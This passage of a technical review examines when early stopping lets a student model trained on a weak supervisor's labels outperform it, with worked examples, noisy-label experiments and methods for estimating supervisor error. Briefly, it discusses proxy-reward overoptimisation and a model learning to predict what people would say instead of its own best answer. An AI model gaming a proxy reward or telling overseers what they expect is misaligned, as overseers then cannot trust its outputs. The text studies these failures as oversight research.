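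These steps assume that the set is convex, that the student reaches the exact minimum over all possible inputs, and that the student can represent the truth. The set is convex if the developer freezes the pretrained model and trains only a final linear layer, but usually not if the whole network changes. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms. One of these terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

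These terms can be large. In an experiment on predicting how well molecules dissolve, one supervisor's squared error minus the squared misfit was −0.89. A squared error can't be negative, and the student's was 1.39. The theorem was more accurate on synthetic data, where the gain almost exactly equaled the squared misfit, even when a nonlinear function after the final layer made the set non-convex.

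A developer can't tell from the misfit alone whether accuracy was gained or lost, because the misfit can measure either. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the squared misfit roughly matched the accuracy lost. The same thing happened with the usual roles when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, which left the eight-layer student with worse features than its two-layer supervisor.

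Li and Cai construct a case in which even unlimited unlabelled data would not help. The supervisor's outputs and the trained student are identical under two possible ground truths, so the squared misfit is 1 under both. However, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. The theorem doesn't apply here because the student can't represent part of the truth.

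### Why the theorem does not cover early stopping

An early-stopped student has not reached the point nearest to the weak labels, so the first step of the proof fails. For example, a student that has not started training has a large misfit but no gain, because its misfit includes all the truth it has yet to learn.

Li and Cai give an exact formula for students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels. It has the same two parts as in an inverse problem, plus a product term that would average to zero if the supervisor's errors were random:

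squared error = ‖unlearned truth‖² + ‖absorbed error‖² − 2⟨unlearned truth, absorbed error⟩

The angle brackets denote the average, over all inputs, of the product of the two quantities inside them. The last term is zero for every possible truth and supervisor only if the student is an orthogonal projection, which learns some patterns completely and the rest not at all. Early stopping leaves most patterns partly learned, so the term is not always zero.

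The extra term can help or hurt. With the supervisor that exaggerated a pattern, the student stopped with 0.2 of the truth unlearned and 0.2 of the supervisor's error absorbed, and the two cancelled exactly. With the supervisor that understated the pattern, the unlearned truth and the absorbed error both made the student understate it too, so their effects added up.

### A worked example with two patterns

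Suppose the ground truth is one pattern, e₁, of strength 1, and the supervisor outputs e₁ + 0.5e₂. Its squared error is 0.25, all of it in the stray pattern e₂. The student starts from zero and learns e₁ at speed 1. If it learns e₂ at speed λ, then

squared misfit = e^(−2t) + 0.25e^(−2λt)

squared error = e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−λt))²

The rule stops training when the squared misfit reaches 0.25. The result depends on how fast the student learns the supervisor's error:

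| Speed of the error pattern | Rule stops at | Squared error at the stop | Lowest squared error | Best stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 0.011 | 0.0006 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Never |

When the student learns the error pattern slowly, the rule removes more than 95% of the supervisor's squared error, although it still stops training too early. When the student learns the error pattern and the truth at the same speed, it ends up slightly worse than its supervisor. When it learns the error pattern quickly, it copies the error before it has learned half of the truth. Every step after that helps, but the rule stops training while the student's squared error is twice the supervisor's.

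The rule can also give a poor result when the error estimate is slightly wrong. With the error speed at 0.01, different thresholds for the squared misfit give these results:

| Threshold | Stopping time | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.057 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 2.25 | 0.011 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 0.076 |

Overestimating the supervisor's squared error by 20% makes the student's about five times larger, while underestimating it by 20% reduces the student's to about a quarter. The student learns the truth quickly and the supervisor's error slowly, so stopping a little late does much less harm than stopping a little early. But a severe underestimate is also harmful, because it gives the student time to absorb much of the supervisor's error. The best threshold is about 0.23.

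This supervisor reproduces the true pattern at full strength, whereas those that Medvedev and colleagues analyse understate it. If a supervisor instead outputs 0.8e₁ + 0.4e₂, again with an error speed of 0.01, its squared error is 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from understating the true pattern and 0.16 from the stray pattern. The rule stops training at about t = 1.3, when the student's squared error is 0.17. That is barely better than the supervisor's error, and stopping at the best time would reduce it to 0.041.

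The threshold is too high because it includes the 0.04, which no stopping time can remove. With a threshold of 0.16, the rule would stop at t = 2.25 with a squared error of 0.081. To make this correction, a developer would need to know how the supervisor's error divides between the two patterns.

The rule prevents any training when a supervisor of this kind has a squared error L of 0.5 or more, on the scale where answering zero has a squared error of 1. The supervisor's outputs have an average square of 1 − L, which is also the squared misfit of a student that answers zero. Since the student answers zero before training, its misfit is already at or below the threshold L.

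Knowing δ exactly is not enough either. The first supervisor had outputs e₁ + 0.5e₂ and an error speed of 0.01. Suppose the truth were instead 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. The supervisor's squared error would still be 0.25, but the error would be in the fast pattern. The developer would see the same labels and training curve, so they would stop at the same time, 2.25. The student's squared error would then be 0.39 instead of 0.011.

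### Stopping when agreement reaches the supervisor's accuracy

For class labels, the rule stops training when the share of labels the student does not match equals the supervisor's error rate. Each unmatched label is either a correct label the student has not learned or a supervisor error it has avoided. Since every supervisor error is either avoided or copied, the number of correct labels not learned then equals the number of errors copied.

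Take 100 yes-or-no questions and a supervisor that gets 70 right. The rule stops training when the student agrees with 70 of its answers, but the student's accuracy at that point could be anything from 40% to 100%:

| Correct labels not learned | Errors copied | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 15 | 15 | 70% |
| 21 | 21 | 58% |
| 30 | 30 | 40% |

The third row shows what happens if the student's disagreements are unrelated to whether the supervisor is right. The student beats its supervisor only if more than half of its 30 disagreements are on questions the supervisor gets wrong. The range of possible student accuracies is narrower for better supervisors. If the supervisor is 90% accurate, the student is at least 80% accurate when training stops.

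In Oh and colleagues' artificial task, stopping by the rule can produce an almost perfect student when there is plenty of data. The student's accuracy peaks early in training, and at that point the student predicts the true label for every training example, so its agreement with the weak labels equals the supervisor's accuracy on those examples.

With less data, the student's agreement with its training labels is misleading. In the runs with 75 and 2,000 examples, the student at first fitted those labels faster than it improved on new inputs, so a rule based on them would probably have stopped training too early. Measuring agreement on weakly labelled questions held out of training avoids this. With 1,000 such questions, a measured agreement of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

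By the end of training, Burns and colleagues' language models often agreed with their supervisors' labels at a rate well above the supervisors' accuracy, so this rule would have stopped many of them sooner. It is unknown whether the rule would have stopped them near their peak accuracy.

### A noise-rate rule for mislabelled photographs

*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tests almost the same rule on image classifiers trained on noisy labels. Training stops when the training error falls to the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. If 40% of the labels are wrong, training stops once the network matches 60% of all the labels.

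This use of the discrepancy principle relies on networks' tendency to learn easy, general patterns before memorising exceptions. If a network learned every correct label before any wrong one, its training error would equal the noise rate exactly when it had learned all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones.

Song and colleagues describe the best stopping point with two measures. Memorisation precision is the share of the labels the network has learned that are correct, and memorisation recall is the share of all correct labels that it has learned. Precision starts high and falls while recall rises, and they aim to stop where the two cross. When the network has learned as many labels as there are correct ones, precision and recall have the same denominator, so they are equal. The noise-rate rule therefore finds the crossing point even if the network learns some wrong labels early.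 It doesn't guarantee that precision and recall are high there, or that accuracy on new photographs peaks there.

Song and colleagues compared the noise-rate rule with stopping at the lowest error on a clean validation set, which for two of their datasets was 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. The noise-rate rule did worse overall. They attribute this to networks learning some wrong labels before they have learned all the correct ones, and expect that stopping a little earlier would help. These results don't isolate the effect of stopping, because after the stop their method continued training on the labels the network had already learned.

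Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data*, tested the noise-rate rule without the second phase. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and corrupted the labels in two ways. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any other class at random, while pair noise always replaces it with the same wrong class. The figures are accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs:

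| Dataset and noise | Best epoch | Noise-rate rule | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.0% | 83.2% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 75.9% | 70.7% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair | 88.3% | 84.2% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair | 77.8% | 73.6% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 59.0% | 56.4% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 46.7% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair | 58.0% | 56.4% | 54.0% |
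| CIFAR-100, 40% pair | 43.7% | 40.3% | 39.7% |

The rule beat training to the end in all eight cases. In seven of them, it achieved 61% to 82% of the improvement that stopping at the best time would have brought. In the eighth, CIFAR-100 with 40% pair noise, it achieved only 15%. These tests used the exact noise rate, which a developer with a weak supervisor would have to estimate.

The rule stopped training too late with symmetric noise, but too early in the two-pattern example. In the figures Kamabattula and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, precision was 95% and recall was 80% at the best epoch, so the network matched only about 42% of the labels. The rule did not stop training until the network matched half of them, and by then precision had fallen to 86%. The rule gives equal weight to a correct label not yet learned and a wrong label already learned, but learning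 wrong labels evidently harmed accuracy on new photographs more than missing correct ones did.

The type of noise also affects how soon a network learns the wrong labels. Song and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, and it memorised wrong labels sooner under pair noise than under symmetric noise. They also compared the training loss on correctly and wrongly labelled photographs when the network matched half of its labels. The two groups' losses were easy to tell apart under symmetric noise, but overlapped closely under pair noise and in a set of food photographs from the web with real labelling errors.

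A likely reason is that pair noise follows a pattern the network can learn. A weak supervisor's mistakes probably resemble pair noise more than symmetric noise, so a student may learn many of those mistakes before the rule stops training.

*Robust Learning by Self-Transition for Handling Noisy Labels* (2020) still ties the stopping point to the noise rate, but estimates that rate by fitting two bell curves to the training losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. The rate is harder to estimate when the losses of the two groups overlap, as they did under pair noise.

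### A similar rule for imperfect rewards

Reinforcement learning has a related stopping problem. Developers often can't write down the true reward, so they train on a proxy, such as a model of human ratings. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the true reward can rise and then fall as training increases the proxy reward. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids.

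We can describe a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, and the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward can be measured as an angle. Training at first moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, which also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, for example because it already takes some action every time it can. It then has to change direction, which may lower the true reward.

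The stopping rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the largest possible rate. For a bound of 30 degrees, this threshold is half the largest rate. Below the threshold, further training would lower the policy's score on at least one reward function within the bound, and that function might be the true one.

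The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it often stopped while the true reward was still rising, because it is designed for the worst case. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Both rules require a bound on the error in the model's training signal, but a wrong bound has different consequences for each. If θ is too large, the rule of Karwowski and colleagues stops training too soon but still prevents the true reward from falling. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as never stopping. Under the discrepancy principle, neither error is safe for weak labels, because a student stopped too soon can be worse than its supervisor. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive but reliable source of true reward, such as expert judgement. A developer may have no such source for a student that already outperforms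 the available experts.

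## Random and systematic supervisor errors

The discrepancy principle measures a supervisor's error only by its size. Two supervisors that are each right on 70% of questions give the same stopping threshold, even if one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them because it always prefers the longer answer. The student can learn to reproduce the second supervisor's mistakes because they follow a pattern, but it can't learn to predict random ones.

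### Kinds of label error

Researchers who study noisy labels classify errors by what determines the chance of a wrong label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines symmetric, class-dependent and input-dependent errors. When a model labels the data, the input alone usually determines the label, which is an extreme case of input dependence.

| Kind of error | What determines whether a label is wrong | Example |
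|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Chance, at the same rate for every item | A labeller gets 20% of all photographs wrong, choosing any other class |
| Class-dependent | Chance, at a rate that depends on the correct class | A labeller calls 30% of cats dogs, but only 5% of dogs cats |
| Input-dependent | Chance, at a rate that also depends on the item | A labeller misjudges half of the blurred photographs and few of the sharp ones |
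| Fixed function of the input | The item alone | A model marks every answer longer than 200 words as correct |

The pair noise in the earlier photograph experiments is class-dependent.

A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities each time it receives the same input. Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's most probable move as the label for chess and its probabilities as the labels for the language tasks, so neither kind of label depended on chance. Sampling an answer adds some randomness, but often not much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by small models. When one model answered the same question twice, the errors in its two answers correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the setting.

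"Noise" is an imprecise word for a supervisor's errors because it can mean either random or systematic ones. If a supervisor flips 30% of yes-or-no labels at random, the correct answer is still the more common label for every kind of question, so more labels make it easier to identify. But if the errors are a fixed function of the input, more labels only give a better estimate of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

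Some fixed functions are hard to learn, though. Suppose a supervisor is wrong whenever the number of letters in a question is divisible by seven. Its errors are predictable in principle, but a language model would struggle to find the rule, so they would affect training much as random errors do. How well stopping works depends on how fast the student learns the errors compared with the task. In the earlier two-pattern example, changing only that speed raised the squared error at the stop from 0.011 to 0.50.

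### Supervisors with the same accuracy but different errors

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error type with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The activations came from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family as it processed SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a probe that used only the first k numbers in each activation. It learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labelled another 13,000. The student was a probe that could use more of the numbers, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra ones zero weight.

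The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own, which the student can imitate perfectly | Little or no improvement on the supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same accuracy as the supervisor's labels | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| The errors of a supervisor with k = 300, plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the supervisor before the flips |

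When the supervisor's errors were easy to imitate, the student agreed with the supervisor on new questions far more often than the supervisor was right, so the student had copied many mistakes. When a supervisor makes both random and systematic errors, training can remove the random ones and leave the systematic ones. For example, if a supervisor is 80% accurate and someone then flips a fifth of its labels at random, only 68% of the labels are correct. A student that averages out the flips scores 80%, but more labels of this kind won't raise its score further.

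These are final scores, so they don't show when a developer should have stopped. For that, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on labels that all had the same error rate as a real weak model's, but with the errors in different places. The students' final scores varied widely, and so did the course of training:

- With a real weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then learned the errors.
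- With errors on the longest questions, students began to learn the errors much sooner.
- With random errors, students often kept improving throughout.

The best stopping time can therefore be early, late or never for supervisors of identical accuracy.

A student may learn some of the task before it learns to reproduce even the errors on long questions, because reproducing them requires working out the correct answer and then reversing it. Reproducing a person's mistakes doesn't always require this. If fluent writing misleads the person, a student can learn that fluent answers get good labels without learning anything about which answers are correct.

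### Why a biased supervisor can limit every stopping time

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, distinguish a noisy supervisor, whose errors average to zero, from a biased one, whose errors do not. Their student ends up between its starting point and the weak labels, which is roughly what happens when fine-tuning lasts only a few epochs. If w is the weight on the weak labels, then with a biased supervisor

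student's expected squared error ≥ w²B + (1 − w)²S + w(1 − w)C

B is the supervisor's squared bias and S is the starting model's. C is never negative in this setting, because the two models' errors point in similar directions. If B and S are both 1, the first two terms add up to at least 0.5, so the error can't fall below 0.5, whatever w is and however many labels there are. If the supervisor's errors are random instead, a student that relies entirely on the labels has no bias, and more labels bring it closer to the truth.

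This result is more pessimistic than those of Medvedev and colleagues because the inputs vary equally in every direction. A student trained by gradient descent would learn every pattern at the same speed, so it couldn't learn the truth before the errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that mixing two biased sources generally can't produce an estimate that converges to the truth.

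As an example, Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers that Falcon 7B, a weaker model, had written in the voice of a pirate. The student learned the voice, but when they asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct", it gave none. The original GPT-3.5 could answer the question.

A supervisor can also acquire a bias from the mix of examples it learned from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of cows, which usually appear in pastures, and camels, which usually appear in deserts. A supervisor may learn to identify the animal by its background. In the paper's theory, a student with enough weak labels always improves on its supervisor if unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the two models' training sets. If they are more common in one set than the other, the student may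 fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels.

### The argument that early stopping will fail for more capable models

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is a small model. If people supervise a much more capable model, early stopping could fail for the following reasons:

1. Future models will represent human judgement well, including the mistakes people make.
2. Human mistakes will therefore be easy for these models to learn from human labels.
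3. A model will learn the mistakes no later than it learns the task.

If all of this is true, the student never reaches a point where it has learned the task but not the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors easy to imitate, but the conclusion about stopping also depends on when the student learns the errors relative to the task.

They connect the warning to theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. Christiano and colleagues worried that a model would learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. Training to the end favours predicting the person, because that matches the labels better than the truth does. But we can't tell from this argument which behaviour the model learns first.

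Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easy imitation by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could simply copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding the term that rewards confident predictions raised it only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The student loses almost all its advantage when imitation is this easy, but no real model would be given a person's answer to each new question.

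### How well models predict human judgement

Models can already predict some human responses well, particularly after training on human data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur explained over 90% of the variation in people's responses on some tasks but under 10% on others. In another project, simulations of individual people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. That figure is hard to interpret because predicting the most common answers would also score well.

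Predicting mistakes seems harder. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that capable models still solved problems correctly when prompted to act as weaker students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that fine-tuned models generally reproduced students' errors better than prompted ones. The only exception was a model whose prompt included information about the exact errors.

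The failures of prompted models give little reassurance that a student won't learn its supervisor's errors, because training on weak labels fine-tunes the student on those errors, and fine-tuning worked better than prompting.

### Whether human mistakes are easy to learn

The best evidence that students do not easily imitate their supervisors' errors is that larger students copied small models' errors less than smaller students did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses each student's ceiling model, which was trained on better labels, as a control. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. These students were trained with the objective that rewards confidence, so ordinary fine-tuning might have led to more copying.

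Small models' mistakes may be unusually hard to imitate, however, because large models have had little practice at predicting them.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks fitted human errors in the labels of CIFAR photographs more easily than artificial errors, even though the two sets of labels had matching error rates for each class. This is probably because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, which have features in common.

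*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) tested whether networks learned label errors as patterns or memorised them one by one. It compared networks trained with and without a particular photograph. If networks trained without the photograph still predicted its wrong label, they must have learned the error from other examples. This happened more often with human errors than with artificial class-dependent ones.

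Human mistakes therefore contain patterns that a network can learn. But both studies compare one kind of error with another, while a stopping rule depends on how easily the network learns the errors compared with the task.

### Whether students learn the mistakes before the task

Even if a supervisor's errors are easy to learn, the student may not learn them before it learns the task. A more capable model may represent human mistakes better, but it probably also represents the task better and needs fewer examples to identify it from the labels. If it learns both ten times faster, the best stopping time comes ten times sooner, but the student can be just as accurate at that point. Early stopping fails only if learning of the errors speeds up more than learning of the task.

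The correct answer isn't always the most prominent feature in a model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train a model without labels or with labels for easy examples only. Although the prompt asked whether each political statement was factually correct, all but one of the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. If human labellers made politically biased mistakes, a student might learn the bias first.

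Direct tests with human labels are rare. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two blog posts a man had written. People answered 60% of the test questions correctly. A model reached 80% with correct labels, and also with labels it had generated itself by looking for a consistent set. It scored below 80% with the human labels in its prompt.

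This doesn't prove that the model copied human biases. Only 53.8% of the human labels in the prompt were correct, so they contained very little information about the task. The model also learned from examples in its prompt, not from fine-tuning, so there was no training length to choose.

In the same study, training on human labels of replies' helpfulness and harmlessness also produced worse results than training on the model's own labels. Each training example had one person's label, while the test used the majority vote of four people. The test could therefore detect one person's lapses, but not a bias that most people shared, because the majority vote would reflect it too. Neither experiment shows whether a student trained on human labels improves before it learns the labellers' mistakes.

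### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A student may also share some of its supervisor's mistakes before training starts, and this limits what early stopping can achieve. Let a be the typical size of the student's starting error, b the size of the supervisor's, and r the correlation between them. If the student learns every pattern at the same speed and has moved a share w of the way to the weak labels, then

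squared error = (1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

If the two models' errors, a and b, are equal, the best stopping point is halfway, where the squared error is (1 + r)/2 times its starting value. The student can therefore halve its squared error if the two models' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but can reduce it by only 10% if their correlation is 0.8. If a and b differ, stopping partway gives a lower error than either model only if r is below the smaller error divided by the larger. For example, a supervisor whose error is twice the student's can help only if r is below 0.5.

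Language-model experiments show the same tendency. *Great Models Think Alike* measures similarity as agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would predict. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for them weakened it to −0.35.

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

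More capable models tend to have more errors in common. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike* found it among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that capability predicted correlated mistakes among models trading in a simulated market, but having the same provider did not.

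Errors in the benchmarks could account for some of the trend. If an answer key is wrong, two very accurate models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Answer-key errors probably aren't the main cause of shared errors in general, at least for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found possible mistakes in 5.5% of its answer key, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

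Choosing a supervisor from a different model family reduces shared errors only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple probes to read 15 open models' judgements of true and false claims. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type of probe, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

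How models write may predict their shared errors better than who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' replies together, which indicates how much structure the replies share. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, though the correlation averaged only about −0.22.

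Some capable models fail differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

The growing similarity among capable models is consistent with the finding that larger students copy small supervisors less, because two capable models can share many errors with each other and few with a much smaller model. But it complicates the choice of supervisor. A supervisor almost as capable as the student gives more accurate labels, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones the student already makes, and changing when training stops can't remove those.

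## Estimating a supervisor's error rate without ground truth

The discrepancy principle stops training when the misfit falls to δ, the size of the supervisor's error, so a developer who has only weak labels must first estimate δ. Bakushinskii proved in 1984 that, for an ill-posed inverse problem, no rule that uses only the data, without the noise level δ, can guarantee for every form of noise that its estimates approach the true cause as the noise shrinks. According to *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022), this is why specialists call rules that ignore the noise level "heuristic".

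*Regularization of Inverse Problems* gives a short proof:

1. Suppose such a rule exists, and apply it to exact data. Exact data also count as noisy data with a noise level as small as we like, so the rule must return exactly the true cause.
2. Take a series of exact datasets that get closer and closer to another exact dataset, y. By step 1, the rule returns the true cause of each one.
3. Each dataset in the series is also a noisy version of y, with noise that shrinks to zero. The rule's answers must therefore approach the true cause of y.
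4. Nearby data thus always have nearby causes, which means that the problem was not ill-posed.

Estimating the error rate is difficult because the same dataset could be an exact record of one cause or a noisy record of another. In the slow direction of the earlier three-direction example, two causes that differ by 1 produce data that differ by only 0.01. Someone who knows that the noise is below 0.001 can tell the two causes apart, but someone who doesn't know the noise level can't.

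The theorem doesn't cover problems with finitely many unknowns, although a rule for these has to depend on how many there are. Its proof uses only noise that some cause could have produced, but random noise usually has a part that no cause could produce, which a rule can use to estimate the noise level.

A rule can also succeed if its user knows what kind of random noise to expect. Becker (2010), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, showed this for Gaussian white noise. If the noise-free data are smooth, neighbouring measurements differ almost entirely because of noise, so half their average squared difference is about equal to the noise variance. Becker used this estimate in a version of Lepskii's method and proved that the result converges. But if the noise can have any distribution with zero mean and bounded variance, no rule that uses only the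 data is guaranteed to converge.

Comparing a supervisor's labels on similar questions exposes its errors only if the errors vary more between those questions than the correct labels do. A supervisor that marks every long answer as correct makes the same mistake on similar questions, so the comparison would not expose it.

### What one fixed supervisor's labels leave open

A similar ambiguity affects class labels. Suppose a supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and a student disagrees with it on 30. The supervisor's error rate is zero if the supervisor is always right, and 30% if the student is always right. The developer sees the same labels, student and training curve in both cases. More labels from the same supervisor would not distinguish these cases, so any estimate of its error rate needs an assumption or information from another source.

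Li and Cai constructed two possible truths that give the same supervisor outputs very different squared errors, 3.25 and 11.25. They prove that, under one of the two truths, any procedure without correct labels will misjudge at least half the time whether the student beats its supervisor.

In the example, a second supervisor doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Subtracting one supervisor's outputs from the other's cancels both the truth and any error they share, leaving only the difference between their errors.

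### Repeated measurements

An engineer who doesn't know a sensor's noise level can measure the same thing many times. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, turned this practice into a stopping rule with a guarantee. Given n measurements Y₁, …, Yₙ with average Ȳ, they estimate the noise in the average as

δ_est = s/√n, where s² = Σ‖Yᵢ − Ȳ‖² / (n − 1)

They then apply the discrepancy principle to Ȳ with this estimate. As n grows, the result converges in probability to the true cause. The user doesn't have to know the noise distribution, but the measurements must be independent, identically distributed and unbiased.

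The method occasionally fails badly because it underestimates the noise. In simulations of a heat-flow problem with occasional very large errors, 37 of 200 runs with 1,000 measurements gave outlying results, as did 18 of 200 runs with 100,000. In the runs that failed, the true noise was on average about 1.9 times the estimate. With 1,000 measurements, these failures raised the root-mean-square relative error over all 200 runs to 572. An "emergency stop", which limits how far the method can go whatever the misfit, reduced that error to 0.66. A cap on training time might similarly protect a student against a bad estimate of δ.

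The requirement that measurements be unbiased is the main obstacle for weak labels. If every measurement contains the same bias b, then Yᵢ = y + b + εᵢ, and

Yᵢ − Ȳ = εᵢ − ε̄

where ε̄ is the average of the random errors. The bias has disappeared, so no number of repeats will reveal it. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.4. After 100 measurements, the estimated noise is 0.04, but the actual error of the average is about 0.30. More repeats make this worse, because the estimate shrinks towards zero while the bias stays the same. The rule would then train the student until it had copied nearly all the bias.

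Language models repeat many of their own mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and sampled ten judgements of each. On a balanced set of questions, two judgements of the same item had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.93. When N judgements have correlation ρ, they contain about as much information as

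N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The ten judgements were thus worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

Zhang and Martinez also tested a standard method for estimating error rates from repeated judgements, which assumes that a model's judgements of an item are independent given the correct verdict. Compared with human labels, the method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value. If errors were independent, a model would rarely make the same mistake ten times in a row, so when a model confidently repeats a mistake, the method treats its verdict as probably right.

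Adding a parameter for the correlation improved the estimates. On the balanced set, the new 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The improved method needs at least five judgements per item and assumes that the model accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It also fails if the correlation is exactly 1, as it is for a fixed supervisor.

### Comparing three supervisors

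Several supervisors can provide information that repeats of one can't, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that three judges label the same yes-or-no questions, that the two answers are correct equally often, and that each judge is equally accurate on both. Judge i is right with probability pᵢ. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

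Write cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The equation then simplifies to

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves c₁², so

p₁ = ½ + ½ √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

If the agreement rates are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.54, the expression under the root is 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, and judge 1 is 80% accurate. The same calculation gives 70% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the formula also requires that most of the judges do better than guessing.

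When the judges are weak, a small sampling error can change the estimate substantially. With 1,000 questions, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the measured agreement between judges 2 and 3 were 0.52 instead of 0.54, the formula would give an accuracy of 92% for judge 1.

Shared errors do more damage, because more questions don't help. Three identical judges who are 70% accurate always agree, so the formula gives each of them 100%. Partial correlation also inflates the estimate. For three judges who are each 70% accurate:

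| Correlation between errors | Agreement of each pair | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.21 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.39 | 74% | 85% |
| 0.56 | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who used one of the inflated figures would set δ too low and train the student for too long.

### Dawid and Skene's method and its successors

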